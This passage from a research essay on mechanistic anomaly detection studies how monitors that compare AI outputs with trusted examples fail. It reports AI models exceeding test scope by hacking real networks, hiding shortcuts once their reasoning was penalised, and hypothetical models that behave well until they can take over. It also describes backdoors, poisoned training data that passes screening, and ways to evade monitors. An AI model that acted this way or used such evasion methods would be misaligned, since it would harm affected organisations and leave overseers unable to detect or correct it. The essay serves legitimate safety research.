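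Running several detectors together would probably help less than hoped. Johnston and colleagues found that two common detectors based on representations succeeded and failed on nearly the same tasks and layers (correlation 0.97). Detectors that estimate how much each part of the network contributes to the answer were more independent (correlation 0.60), but simply combining the two kinds of information did not improve performance.

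Using the new questions improved detection. The best detector fitted only to trusted questions had a mean AUROC of 0.852 for Mistral and 0.762 for Llama, while one that also used the unlabelled test questions reached 0.936 and 0.791. However, Bob's answers were common enough in the test data that they could form a visible group, and there would be no such group if only one output in 100,000 were abnormal.

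AUROC also doesn't show how much a shift increases false alarms. It measures how well the scores separate Alice's hard questions from Bob's, not how far both have moved from the trusted ones. For example, if the trusted questions score between 1 and 2, Alice's hard questions between 5 and 6, and Bob's between 7 and 8, the AUROC is a perfect 1, but a threshold calibrated on the trusted questions would flag every answer to a hard question. To find the right threshold, the designers would need vetted hard questions, which they don't have.

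### Good outputs with unusual causes

Some normal-looking shifts do change the mechanism for the better. Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond in any of the trusted situations. One night a thief arrives, and the AI system stops him with a trapdoor it has never used before. The camera shows the diamond because it is still there, but it is there for a new reason. In a post for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano acknowledges that a monitor may flag this defence just as it would flag a thief tampering with the camera, in which case anomaly detection would "work too well".

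How much this matters depends on what people want from the system. Christiano points out that a system limited to familiar kinds of solution could still perform far better than people. He adds that when the worry is a model turning against its users, it may be acceptable to flag every unfamiliar situation for someone to check. A reader of the Alignment Research Center post replied that in the typical important case, such as the search for a cancer cure, the model acts for unusual reasons. If people want a model to find something new, its best outputs may have the least support from trusted examples.

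Christiano's proposed remedy uses a second sensor. The diamond sits on a pressure plate, and normally the camera and the plate agree because both respond to the same fact, that the diamond is safe. A clever defence preserves that fact, whereas tampering has to deceive each sensor separately. The monitor looks for this difference in four steps:

1. Take as the behaviour to explain that the camera and the plate both look undisturbed.
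2. Consider every explanation that accounts for at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of this behaviour on the trusted set, where $\varepsilon$ again allows for bad cases that the designers have missed.
3. For the new input, keep only the explanations that also account for the camera's reading and the plate's reading taken separately.
4. Among these, find the one that accounts for the least of the agreement between the two sensors. If it leaves the agreement unexplained, raise the alarm.

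In the trapdoor case, an explanation of either sensor's reading must include the fact that the trapdoor kept the diamond safe. It must also include the fact that a safe diamond makes both sensors look right, because that explains why they agree on the trusted set. Together, these facts explain why the sensors agree on the new input, so the monitor does not flag it.

Suppose the thief has tampered with both sensors. An explanation can include the tampering with the camera and with the plate as separate facts and leave out the connection between them. That connection contributes almost nothing on the trusted set, so an explanation without it loses less than $\varepsilon$. This explanation accounts for each reading but not for their agreement, so the monitor raises the alarm.

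Christiano thinks the problem can't be fixed with a single sensor, because nothing distinguishes the diamond's safety from other causes of the reading. The two-sensor version was only a sketch, and he had mostly set it aside until there was a workable definition of an explanation. It also covers only new ways of keeping the diamond safe. If the AI system replaced a broken camera with a different type, the route from the diamond to the picture would be new, and the monitor might well raise a false alarm.

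Tampering can also have a single cause. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) describes a test in which the vault is an object in a computer program, and several checks convert it to text and look for the word "Diamond". A program can remove the diamond and then alter the conversion so that it always produces that word, and this one change may deceive several checks at once. The definition that Christiano lacked would determine whether an explanation can include this change for each check but leave out the agreement it produces between them.

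### A familiar way of acting in an unfamiliar place

A shift in inputs can be dangerous precisely because the model behaves as usual. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. According to their prompts, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. In the three cases it disclosed first, Anthropic had given the models a standard exercise in breaking into another machine on the network and retrieving a hidden piece of information.

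Nobody is known to have computed a support score for these runs, so they can serve only as an illustration. Suppose that a monitor's trusted set had contained successful runs of the same exercise in a properly isolated network, where the model is supposed to break into other machines. If the model then scanned a real company's network, found a weakness and exploited it by the same internal process, a good support score would be high, correctly reflecting the shared mechanism. The behaviour became harmful because of a change in the network, outside the model. A monitor could detect that change only if the model's representations reflected it, or if the real addresses made the input look unusual.

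The models did have some evidence of the difference. Anthropic judged that they had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Explaining away such signs is arguably a distinct mechanism, which would be absent from runs that really were simulated and which a sensitive score might detect. But it may also have been ordinary behaviour for these models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to motivated reasoning and to a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and notes that the company had described both tendencies in earlier reports on its models. If the trusted runs contained the same tendencies, a monitor would treat them as normal.

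In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. To use the other 34 runs as a trusted set, designers would have to decide whether the model stayed within bounds for an acceptable reason or because it found what it was looking for before it needed to go further.

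## What makes an example trustworthy

Someone who calls an example of a model's behaviour trustworthy may mean any of three things:

- The output is correct. For instance, somebody checked the label "airplane" against the picture.
- The content passed screening. A person or a program read the input and the output and found nothing harmful or suspicious.
- The output has a normal origin. The model produced it by a process that people have good grounds to accept.

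The criterion needs examples that arose normally, but people can usually check only correctness and content. Christiano's post for the Alignment Research Center lists cases where neither check would help. In one, a language model writes a story in which a character gets a factual question wrong. The story could read the same whether the model couldn't answer the question itself or could answer it but predicted that the character wouldn't know.

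Researchers who build monitors therefore tend to assume that the model's outputs on trusted examples arose normally. Lyons Keenan and colleagues define the trusted set as examples on which the model "is known to behave normally". *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* (Jenner and co-authors, 2024) describes behaviour on trusted inputs as normal "by assumption".

How much this assumes depends on what the designers fear. If they fear tampering, they can collect forecasts for nights when guards watched the camera, and send someone to the vault to confirm the diamond was there. If they fear a model that behaves well only until it has an opportunity to misbehave, such checks don't help, because that model would behave well during them too. Jenner and co-authors note that the "trusted" data would then just be normal training data.

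### Harmless content with an unusual origin

Subliminal learning, an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, is evidence that harmless content can have an unusual origin. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a language model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators, then train another copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes gives answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

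A model with unusual instructions wrote the lists, and they differ from ordinary lists in some way that can pass its preference on to another model trained on them, even though a reviewer would see only numbers. So a clean screening result is weak evidence that an output has a normal origin.

Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. It appeared with LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters instead of adjusting all the old ones, and disappeared when they trained the whole network. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. In one experiment, student models learned to favour wolves from lists shown under a prompt that introduced the model as ChatGPT. They mentioned wolves in up to 97.9 per cent of their answers under the same prompt, but in only about 1 per cent under a prompt that introduced the model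 as Qwen. The untrained model mentioned them in 8.9 per cent. Subliminal learning is therefore an unreliable way to transmit a trait, but a tester who used only the Qwen prompt would have missed the trait.

Screening can also support trust indirectly, because developers who can't inspect every mechanism may argue that a model trained only on vetted data has probably learned nothing bad. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) shows how this can go wrong even if auditors test the data by training a model on them. The teacher was Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model instructed to answer only in German. It continued 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael, and the lists contained no German. A student model trained only on these lists never used German when answering ordinary questions.

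The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users without the German instruction. The new student answered in German 72.0 per cent of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training on either collection alone did not produce this behaviour. In training sets of 30,000 lists, German answers were most common when 30 per cent of the lists came from the German-speaking teacher, and absent when all or none did.

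Clarke and colleagues offer a simple regression model as a possible explanation. In outline, suppose that the student's tendency to answer in German is

$$a \times (\text{number task}) + b \times (\text{the name Michael}),$$

where each bracket is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. The poisoned examples always contain both features, so they determine only the sum, $a+b=1$. Regularisation, a pressure in training that keeps the learned weights small, assigns most of this sum to the number task. A request for a short story involves no number task, so the student answers in English even if the user is called Michael. The clean examples contain the task without the name or the trait. They push $a$ towards 0, which leaves $b$ close to 1.

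The same pattern appeared with a harmful trait. The poisoned examples were solutions that gamed their grading criteria, paired with instructions asking only for a passing grade. The researchers then measured how often the students gave misaligned (harmful or hostile) answers to unrelated questions. Under instructions about passing, the rate rose from 6.7 per cent when all the training data were poisoned to 15.7 per cent when four-fifths were clean. The rate hardly changed under ordinary instructions, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the difference.

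These language-model experiments all used LoRA, so the effect might be as fragile as subliminal learning. A test on a small image classifier, in which the researchers trained all the parameters, suggests that it is more general. They first trained the classifier on 500 digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch and the false label "7". It then called 9.8 per cent of other patched digits "7". After they added 9,000 correctly labelled digits without a patch to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5 per cent.

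An attacker who can practise against a screen can also select training examples that pass it and still do harm. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude for examples that would get past a monitor like the ones Anthropic uses and still misalign a small research model. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play. The result doesn't show how often bad data would get through in practice, because the researchers deliberately favoured the attacker by giving Claude access to the monitor, and such monitors are only one of Anthropic's defences.

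Ordinary filtering can also fail without an attacker. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied unwanted traits in a version of Google's Gemini, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test. They found that, for some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the training responses removed both traits, but dropping the prompts from training did not. This suggests designers should record which model wrote each example as well as the example's content.

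### Ways out of the circle

To judge a new output, a monitor needs examples that arose normally. If the designers establish that origin by measuring how well other trusted examples support each one, their reasoning is circular, because those other examples need to be verified too. Measuring agreement within the trusted set doesn't help, because a model that judged every film review by the actors' names could give verdicts that support one another perfectly. The designers therefore need some other kind of evidence about where the outputs came from.

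Simple cases are one source of evidence, because we might expect only a few mechanisms to be able to produce the right answer to an easy enough task. But Claude turned out to use two parallel paths even for a small sum, which nobody could have inferred from the answer. Designers who rely on easy cases also lose the false alarm guarantee when harder ones arrive.

Controlled environments let designers check more than the output. Christiano suggests an experiment with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. Two sensors in the grid each report whether one cell is on. In every trusted case, the second sensor fires 200 steps after the first because a glider, a small pattern that moves diagonally, travels from one to the other. In a new case, two separate gliders might produce the same readings by coincidence. The designers can look at the grid to confirm that each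 trusted case had only one glider. This shows what happened in the grid, but not how a network trained to predict the sensor readings arrived at its prediction.

A controlled environment is less informative about motives. Xu described to Filan an AI that constantly checks whether it could get away with murder. In training it never could, so it behaves well. Designers can build an environment where this remains true, but the resulting examples would still come from a model that makes this check.

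Independent evidence about the model's internals would address the problem most directly. Suppose that experts examine a random sample of 3,000 trusted examples and find a normal origin in every one. If their method never misses an abnormal mechanism, they can be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.1 per cent of the trusted set is abnormal. At three hours per example, this would take one person about four and a half years. The work might be acceptable because the designers have to do it only once, whereas they would have to keep inspecting new outputs indefinitely. But current methods recover only part of a model's computation, so they can miss abnormal mechanisms.

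Auditing the whole model takes less work. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the audits that Anthropic conducts before releasing a model. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of two benign ones. This evidence isn't circular, because it doesn't depend on a support score. However, an audit that misses half of such saboteurs would still catch all three one time in eight. The researchers also hadn't trained the saboteurs to conceal what they were doing, and concealed sabotage is the case that matters most for a trusted set.

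The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes another approach, a hoped-for pipeline that begins by monitoring training to detect structure as it enters the model. If this worked, designers would know something about a mechanism's origin before the model had produced any outputs for them to vet.

### A few bad examples in the trusted set

No check is perfect, so designers need to know how much damage a few bad examples would do. Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested this with their influence score on an image classifier whose backdoor responds to a faint pattern blended into the picture. They replaced part of the trusted set with pictures that carried either the same trigger or a different one. In another test, they added random noise to every trusted picture. The table gives the AUROC for detecting backdoored pictures.

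| Trusted set | Mean correlation | Highest class average, correlation | Highest class average, concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.984 | 0.997 | 0.968 |
| 1% with the same trigger | 0.979 | 0.988 | 0.963 |
| 2% with the same trigger | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.951 |
| 5% with the same trigger | 0.931 | 0.878 | 0.908 |
| 5% with a different trigger | 0.983 | 0.997 | 0.966 |
| Strong noise on every picture | 0.985 | 0.717 | 0.933 |

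With a clean trusted set, the score based on class averages ranked a backdoored picture as more normal than a clean one in about 1 pair in 330. When 5 per cent of the trusted pictures carried the same trigger, this happened in about 1 pair in 8.

The class-based score probably fell furthest because the bad examples were concentrated in one class. The standard trusted set had 2,500 pictures in ten classes, so 5 per cent contamination means 125 bad pictures. If the method grouped pictures by the label the classifier gave them, all 125 would be in the attacker's target class and make up about a third of it. Suppose a new backdoored picture has a correlation of 0.3 with clean pictures and 0.9 with other backdoored ones. Contamination would raise its average correlation with the whole trusted set only from 0.30 to 0.33, but would raise its average correlation with the target class to about 0.51.

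Adding pictures with a different trigger to the trusted set made almost no difference. Lyons Keenan and colleagues explain that those pictures engage a different mechanism, so they don't make the backdoored pictures look better supported. But the classifier had been attacked only with the blended pattern, so it may have processed pictures with the other trigger as ordinary, slightly distorted pictures. A stronger test would use a classifier with two working backdoors, contaminating the trusted set with one trigger while testing for the other.

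Lyons Keenan and colleagues conclude that their method is robust to realistic levels of impurity in the trusted set. That is reasonable if bad examples get in by accident, but an attacker who could add them deliberately might push impurity above 5 per cent or concentrate them where the score is most sensitive.

### Christiano's allowance for bad reasons

Christiano's procedure for the vault allows a small share $\varepsilon$ of the trusted behaviour to have bad causes. The monitor accepts a new output only if every set of reasons that explains at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the trusted behaviour also explains the output.

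In the simplest version, there are $N$ separate reasons, and reason $k$ accounts for a share $p_k$ of the trusted behaviour, with the shares adding up to 1. Suppose that reason $k$ alone produced the new output. The set of all the other reasons doesn't explain it, and that set covers $1-p_k$ of the trusted behaviour. The monitor therefore accepts the output if and only if

$$p_k > \varepsilon.$$

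The procedure works perfectly only if each good reason is more common than $\varepsilon$ and the bad reasons have a combined share of at most $\varepsilon$. Every good reason must therefore be more common than all the bad ones combined.

Christiano gives an example in which this fails. Let $\varepsilon$ be one in a billion, and suppose the diamond appears safe for a billion equally common reasons, perhaps a billion types of object permanence (the tendency of things to stay as they are). A new forecast depends on one of these types. The other types still cover $1-\varepsilon$ of the trusted behaviour, so the monitor can't distinguish this type from tampering. The same is true of every other type, so in this extreme case the monitor would flag every forecast, even though all the reasons are good.

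Christiano considers such false alarms manageable and suggests two remedies. One is to make $\varepsilon$ smaller. At half a billionth, the monitor would have to accept all of the billion types. But the designers would need to know that bad reasons account for less than half a billionth of the trusted behaviour. To establish this by inspecting random examples, they would have to examine about six billion without finding a bad one. The other remedy is to have the AI produce a range of plans whose reasons occur about as often as they did in the trusted set, so that tampering remains as rare as it was there.

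The procedure also needs a restriction on which sets of reasons the monitor may consider. Christiano wants the choice to resemble picking terms from a sum. If the monitor could freely sort individual cases into good and bad, it could always find a set that gave a particular verdict, regardless of what had produced the output. He acknowledges that the reasons behind a real network's behaviour won't separate as neatly as they do in the simple version.

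### A model that is strategic throughout

Allowing for some bad examples helps only if they are rare. If a model always behaves well for strategic reasons, every trusted output comes from the strategic process. A new output from the same process then gets strong support, but this shows only that the mechanism hasn't changed.

Christiano hopes a monitor could still detect the moment when such a model turns against its users. He imagines a model that learns to predict videos but really aims to maximise the number of paperclips. During training it predicts accurately because it concludes it must do so to survive. After deployment it gives false predictions to help a robot rebellion.

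The hope depends on what makes the answers vary. Let $h$ be the answer the model believes, and $s$ the answer that best serves its hidden aim. Let $c$ be 0 if it decides to be honest and 1 if it doesn't. Its output is then

$$y = (1-c)\,h + c\,s.$$

On the trusted set, $c$ is always 0, so the outputs vary only because the model's beliefs vary. After the turn, they vary because the strategic answers vary, and perhaps also because the decision itself varies. Both kinds of output may use the same parts of the network, including its knowledge of the world. But a monitor might be able to tell them apart by identifying what explains the variation rather than which parts are active. Jenner and co-authors point out that an attempted takeover has another novel cause, the model's new belief that it can succeed.

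Even if this works, it flags a problem only when the model starts misbehaving. Christiano suggests shutting the system down and retraining it on the flagged example. He adds that this may be inadequate when even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or when people can't judge the flagged example properly.

The main objection is that the decision to be honest may not be separate from the model's beliefs. The model in the example is honest because it believes dishonesty would fail, which is itself a belief about the world. It might perform the same calculation every time, choosing whichever answer best serves its aim, and that answer is honest on the trusted set but not later. Filan made a similar point to Xu, saying that at a high enough level of description, a model that takes over when it can is doing what it always did, because it was always waiting for the opportunity.

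Xu replied that a monitor should flag any part of the explanation that was constant in training and has now changed. If the belief "I could not get away with it" was true in every trusted case and is now false, the old explanation no longer applies. He acknowledged that this would cause false alarms, since many harmless things are also constant in training. For example, a model trained entirely before 2024 will eventually see that date for the first time. A meteor heading for Earth would also be new, and the AI might respond by deflecting it or by using the distraction to rebel. Filan was not sure what notion of mechanism would separate those two responses. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* examines whether we can always tell two mechanisms apart efficiently.

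### Honest, or honest until day 50

In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman described a general form of this problem. In his example, an object is "grue" if it is green and examined before some future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the two disagree about emeralds first examined after that date.

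Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since which words need a date in their definitions depends on the language we start from. Suppose that "bleen" means blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. Someone who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention the date to define "green". Goodman's own solution was that we rely on "green" because people have used it successfully in past predictions, which is a fact about our habits rather than about emeralds.

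Filan's version concerns an AI that plans to play nice every day until day 50 and then take over the world. If training stops at day 40, every trusted example fits both "honest" and "honest until day 50". Call the examples $E$. Since the two hypotheses give the examples the same probability,

$$\frac{P(\text{honest until day 50} \mid E)}{P(\text{honest} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{honest until day 50})}{P(\text{honest})}.$$

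If the conditional hypothesis starts out a hundredth as likely as the unconditional one, it is still a hundredth as likely after a million examples.

The students that Clarke and colleagues trained are a real case of the same kind. Questions without the name Michael, however many, could not distinguish "answers in English" from "answers in English unless the user is Michael". Trusted examples can rule out an exception only if its condition occurs among them. For example, a set with many questions about tax law can rule out "honest except about tax law". A strategic model would therefore misbehave only under conditions that never occur in the set.

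With a network, unlike an emerald, we can look inside for the condition. Xu's answer to the day-50 example relies on this. Anyone explaining why the AI behaves well in training would find that it first checks whether the day is before 50, and would have to include in the explanation that this check always passes. On day 50 the check fails, and the monitor raises the alarm.

But the same program can also be described as looking up each day's entry in its plan and carrying it out, which it does on day 50 exactly as it did on day 3. Day 50 is ordinary under this description, and an anomaly only if the mechanism is "check that the day is before 50". The trusted examples fit both descriptions, so the designers need some other reason to prefer the one that makes day 50 an anomaly.

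## Abnormal outputs that resemble normal ones

The fourth premise is that abnormal outputs rarely get high support scores, even when something selects for a high score. If this is false, even a flawless trusted set is of little use. The premise can fail by coincidence, when a different process leaves the same traces as the normal one, or because training, a search or an attacker selects for outputs that score well.

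### A composite number that passes for a prime

In a post for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano takes an example of coincidence from number theory. Fermat's test is a fast way to check whether a whole number $n$ is prime. Pick a smaller number $a$, called the base, raise it to the power $n$, divide by $n$ and look at the remainder. If $n$ is prime, the remainder is always $a$:

$$a^n \equiv a \pmod n.$$

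Most composite numbers fail Fermat's test for many bases, but 561 (3 × 11 × 17) passes for every base. (If the test instead checks whether $a^{n-1}$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by $n$, 561 passes for every base that shares no factor with it.) The three primes closest to 561 are 557, 563 and 569. If a monitor used known primes as its trusted set and the test result as the output, all three would support the verdict that 561 is prime.

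But 561 passes for a different reason. If a prime $p$ doesn't divide $a$, then $a^{p-1}$ leaves a remainder of 1 on division by $p$, and so does $a$ raised to any multiple of $p-1$. A prime $n$ has only itself as a prime factor, so the exponent only has to be a multiple of $n-1$, and it is exactly $n-1$. The prime factors of 561 are 3, 11 and 17, and its exponent, 560, happens to be a multiple of 2, 10 and 16. The remainder is therefore 1 on division by each factor, and so also by 561.

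Mathematicians call such numbers Carmichael numbers. There are only 43 of them below a million, compared with 78,498 primes, so a randomly chosen number in that range that passes for every base has about a 99.95 per cent chance of being prime. But if somebody asks a program for the smallest number that passes for every base and whose digits add up to 12, the program returns 561, which is a Carmichael number. Any number with that digit sum is a multiple of 3, so no prime qualifies. The extra condition raises the chance of wrongly calling a passing number prime from about 1 in 1,800 to 100 per cent.

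Christiano fears that the same could happen with sensors. Passing the test is like a forecast that a camera will show happy people, and a Carmichael number is like a plan that tampers with the camera. The extra condition might be that the AI system can carry out the plan. If few honest plans meet that condition and many tampering plans do, a search will probably return a tampering plan.

For primes, the Rabin–Miller test separates the two reasons efficiently by repeatedly halving the exponent. With base 2, both $2^{560}$ and $2^{280}$ leave a remainder of 1 on division by 561, but $2^{140}$ leaves 67, so the square of 67 also leaves 1. If 561 were prime, only numbers equivalent to 1 or −1 could have that property, so 561 must be composite. For any odd composite number, at least three-quarters of bases reveal that it is composite, so its chance of passing with 20 random bases is less than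 one in a trillion. This gives the proven limit on the miss rate that a certificate needs. The limit holds even for the most deceptive number a search could find, provided the tester picks the bases after the number is fixed.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hoped to show that an efficient test exists whenever two mechanisms are sufficiently distinct. Christiano didn't know of a single clear counterexample, but he saw only about a 20 per cent chance that some precise version of the claim is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. The claim would have to cover every kind of computation, and its vagueness makes counterexamples hard to recognise.

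Christiano was also worried that the mechanism might be much easier to find than the test. People had Fermat's test long before the 1970s, when they found tests that reliably catch Carmichael numbers. There is no obvious way to turn the old test into the new ones automatically. Similarly, people might be able to train a network that predicts the camera's pictures very well, but not a second network that recognises tampering. If no efficient test existed at all, interpretability would not help. In that case, he writes, the predictor in some sense "doesn't know" whether the people are real.

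### Selecting for a high score

A search makes rare failures common. Let $\beta$ be the probability that the monitor accepts a random abnormal plan. If a system considers $N$ such plans and their chances of passing are independent, the probability that at least one passes is

$$1-(1-\beta)^N.$$

Even if the monitor accepts only 1 in 10,600 abnormal plans, the rate required by the earlier one-in-a-million target, a search through 30,000 abnormal plans has a 94 per cent chance of finding at least one that it accepts. The system will choose such a plan if its forecast looks better than that of any honest plan.

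Training can have the same effect without any explicit search through plans. Reinforcement learning makes the kinds of behaviour that earn high rewards more common. Suppose developers add the support score to the reward for completing a task.

| Behaviour | Reward for the task | Support score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal solution | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Shortcut with low support | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
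| Shortcut with high support | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

With the added score, the normal solution scores higher than the poorly supported shortcut, as the developers intended, but the well-supported shortcut scores highest. If the model starts with the poorly supported shortcut, its average support will rise whether it moves to normal solutions or to better-disguised shortcuts, so the developers can't tell from the average which has happened. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Applying this method to models whose mechanisms researchers already know might show how strongly a support score favours disguised shortcuts.

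*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a different kind of evidence, the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's safety report. The run was small and not part of any production model. Open talk of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, silent shortcuts became about four times as common.

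Somebody who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was cheating much less. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Because this result concerns written reasoning, we can't infer from it how quickly a support score would become misleading under similar pressure.

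A similar accident at OpenAI seems to have done less damage. Some of the models that graded outputs in training had access to the chain of thought (CoT), a model's written reasoning, but OpenAI's measure of how much this reasoning reveals to a monitor stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines this evidence, and the reviewer mostly agreed that a large effect was unlikely.

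That measure could still have missed damage confined to rare cases. In one of the reviewer's scenarios, the model mentions a wish for power in 0.1 per cent of the affected runs, and the graders mark down only those runs. The model could learn to stop mentioning it without changing the rest of its reasoning, so the average measure would stay the same. Such cases matter for a monitor meant to catch rare abnormal outputs.

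Developers may soon rely more on internal evidence. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic researchers expect written reasoning to become less informative as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. The team is therefore working on monitors that inspect a model's representations directly. If developers also trained models to satisfy these monitors, they would put the same kind of pressure on the representations.

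A model's representations can look ordinary when its input is abnormal, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues found this in one of the models they tested. Many adversarial images also kept enough credibility to pass a test based on neighbours.

### A game between an attacker and a defender

All these examples leave open whether a better monitor could always catch up. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this with a mathematical game. It concerns functions that answer 0 or 1 to each input, and both players know which class of functions is allowed, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. The game has four steps:

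1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses a source of inputs $D$ and an original function $f$ from the class.
2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ by drawing an input from $D$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must give the opposite answer to $f$ on the trigger, but differ from $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs:
$$P_{x\sim D}\big(f^*(x)\neq f(x)\big)\le\varepsilon, \qquad f^*(x^*)\neq f(x^*).$$
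4. With equal probability, the defender receives either the original function with a random input, or the backdoored function with the trigger. The defender must decide which it is.

The defender gets a complete description of the function it receives and can see the function's outputs on as many random inputs as time allows, but has no clean copy for comparison. A class of functions is defendable if some defender strategy wins with high probability against every attacker.

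The trigger has to be random because otherwise the attacker could make the two situations identical. Suppose each lock opens for exactly one code. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could choose an original lock that opens for it and a backdoored lock that opens for some other, random code. The original lock would almost never open for a random input, and the backdoored lock wouldn't open for the trigger. In both cases the defender would see a lock with a random code and an input that fails to open it, and could only guess which situation it was.

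Under the actual rules, the attacker must choose the original lock before learning the trigger. A random trigger will almost certainly not open that lock, so the backdoored lock has to open for it. The defender can almost always win by rejecting any input that opens the lock.

### How complexity and computation affect defence

With unlimited computing time, the defender's chances depend mainly on the class's VC dimension, a measure of its flexibility named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function producing every possible pattern of answers. For the locks it is 1. Some locks open for a given code and others don't, but no lock opens for two codes. If the VC dimension is $d$, the best achievable probability of winning is

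$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta(d\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ means that the formula is exact up to a constant factor. The defender does well if the backdoor affects far fewer than one in $d$ inputs. To see why the defender fails otherwise, take $d$ equally common inputs on which every pattern of answers is possible. The attacker can flip the answer on one of them, and none of the other answers gives any hint of what the original was.

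The winning strategy is a kind of support test. The defender records the function's answers on a batch of random inputs and uses a learning algorithm to predict its answer on the new input. The defender repeats this with fresh batches and rejects the new input if most predictions differ from the function's actual answer.

Each batch must be small enough that it probably contains no input affected by the backdoor. For example, batches of about 200,000 are suitable if the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million. With enough batches, the defender's chance of losing is provably at most about 1.5 per cent. This bound covers abnormal cases as well as normal ones, so under these conditions agreement with reference examples does come with a guarantee against missing abnormal cases.

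That strategy takes exponential time, which makes it impractical for large problems. Christiano and colleagues prove that a fast version exists whenever the class is efficiently learnable, meaning that some algorithm can use examples to find, in a reasonable time and with high probability, a function that is wrong on only a small share of inputs. They also find a class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable, though only in a simplified model of computation that gives every program access to the same random function.

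Decision trees are a more natural case in which defence is easier than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches an answer. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender can count the tests applied to a new input and reject the input if there were too many. A backdoor that affects very few inputs requires a long series of tests in either the original tree or the backdoored one. A random trigger seldom reaches such a long series in the original, so a long series is evidence of a backdoor. This check takes no longer than running the tree once and uses no reference examples. The researchers call such defences mechanistic because they examine how the function computed its answer.

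For general circuits (networks of simple logical operations), however, no fast defence exists under standard cryptographic assumptions. This result covers all circuits up to a reasonable size. The proof uses obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but a reader can't efficiently work out how it was built.

The attacker starts with a function whose answers look random to anyone without a secret key. The backdoored version contains a modified key that works for every input except the trigger, along with the opposite answer for the trigger. After obfuscation, the defender can't tell whether the stored answer is the right one or its opposite, and so can't detect the backdoor noticeably better than by guessing. The backdoor affects only one of the $2^n$ possible $n$-bit inputs. The defender has all the information needed to catch it almost every time, but extracting that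 information would take too much computing time.

An abnormal computation can also look ordinary piece by piece. Thomas Read found an example for the same paper, using logical formulas on $n$ yes-or-no inputs. The original function answers "yes" if the last two inputs are both "yes":

$$f = x_{n-1} \text{ and } x_n.$$

The backdoored function also answers "yes" if every input except the last is "yes". The two functions differ on only one of the $2^n$ possible settings of the inputs, or about one in a billion for $n=30$. In Read's nested formula for the backdoored function, every possible combination of signals reaches each logical operation on at least one in eight random settings. A monitor that checked each operation separately would therefore detect nothing rare when the trigger arrived. But a simpler version of the formula has a part that checks whether the first $n-1$ inputs are all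 "yes". For $n=30$, that part is true for only about one in 500 million random settings, so the trigger would stand out.

### From the game to trained networks

A trigger counts in this game only if it changes the answer. So the picture with both an airplane and a checkerboard wouldn't count as abnormal, because its label is "airplane" with or without the backdoor. Even a perfect defender could accept that picture, so winning the game wouldn't establish that an output arose normally.

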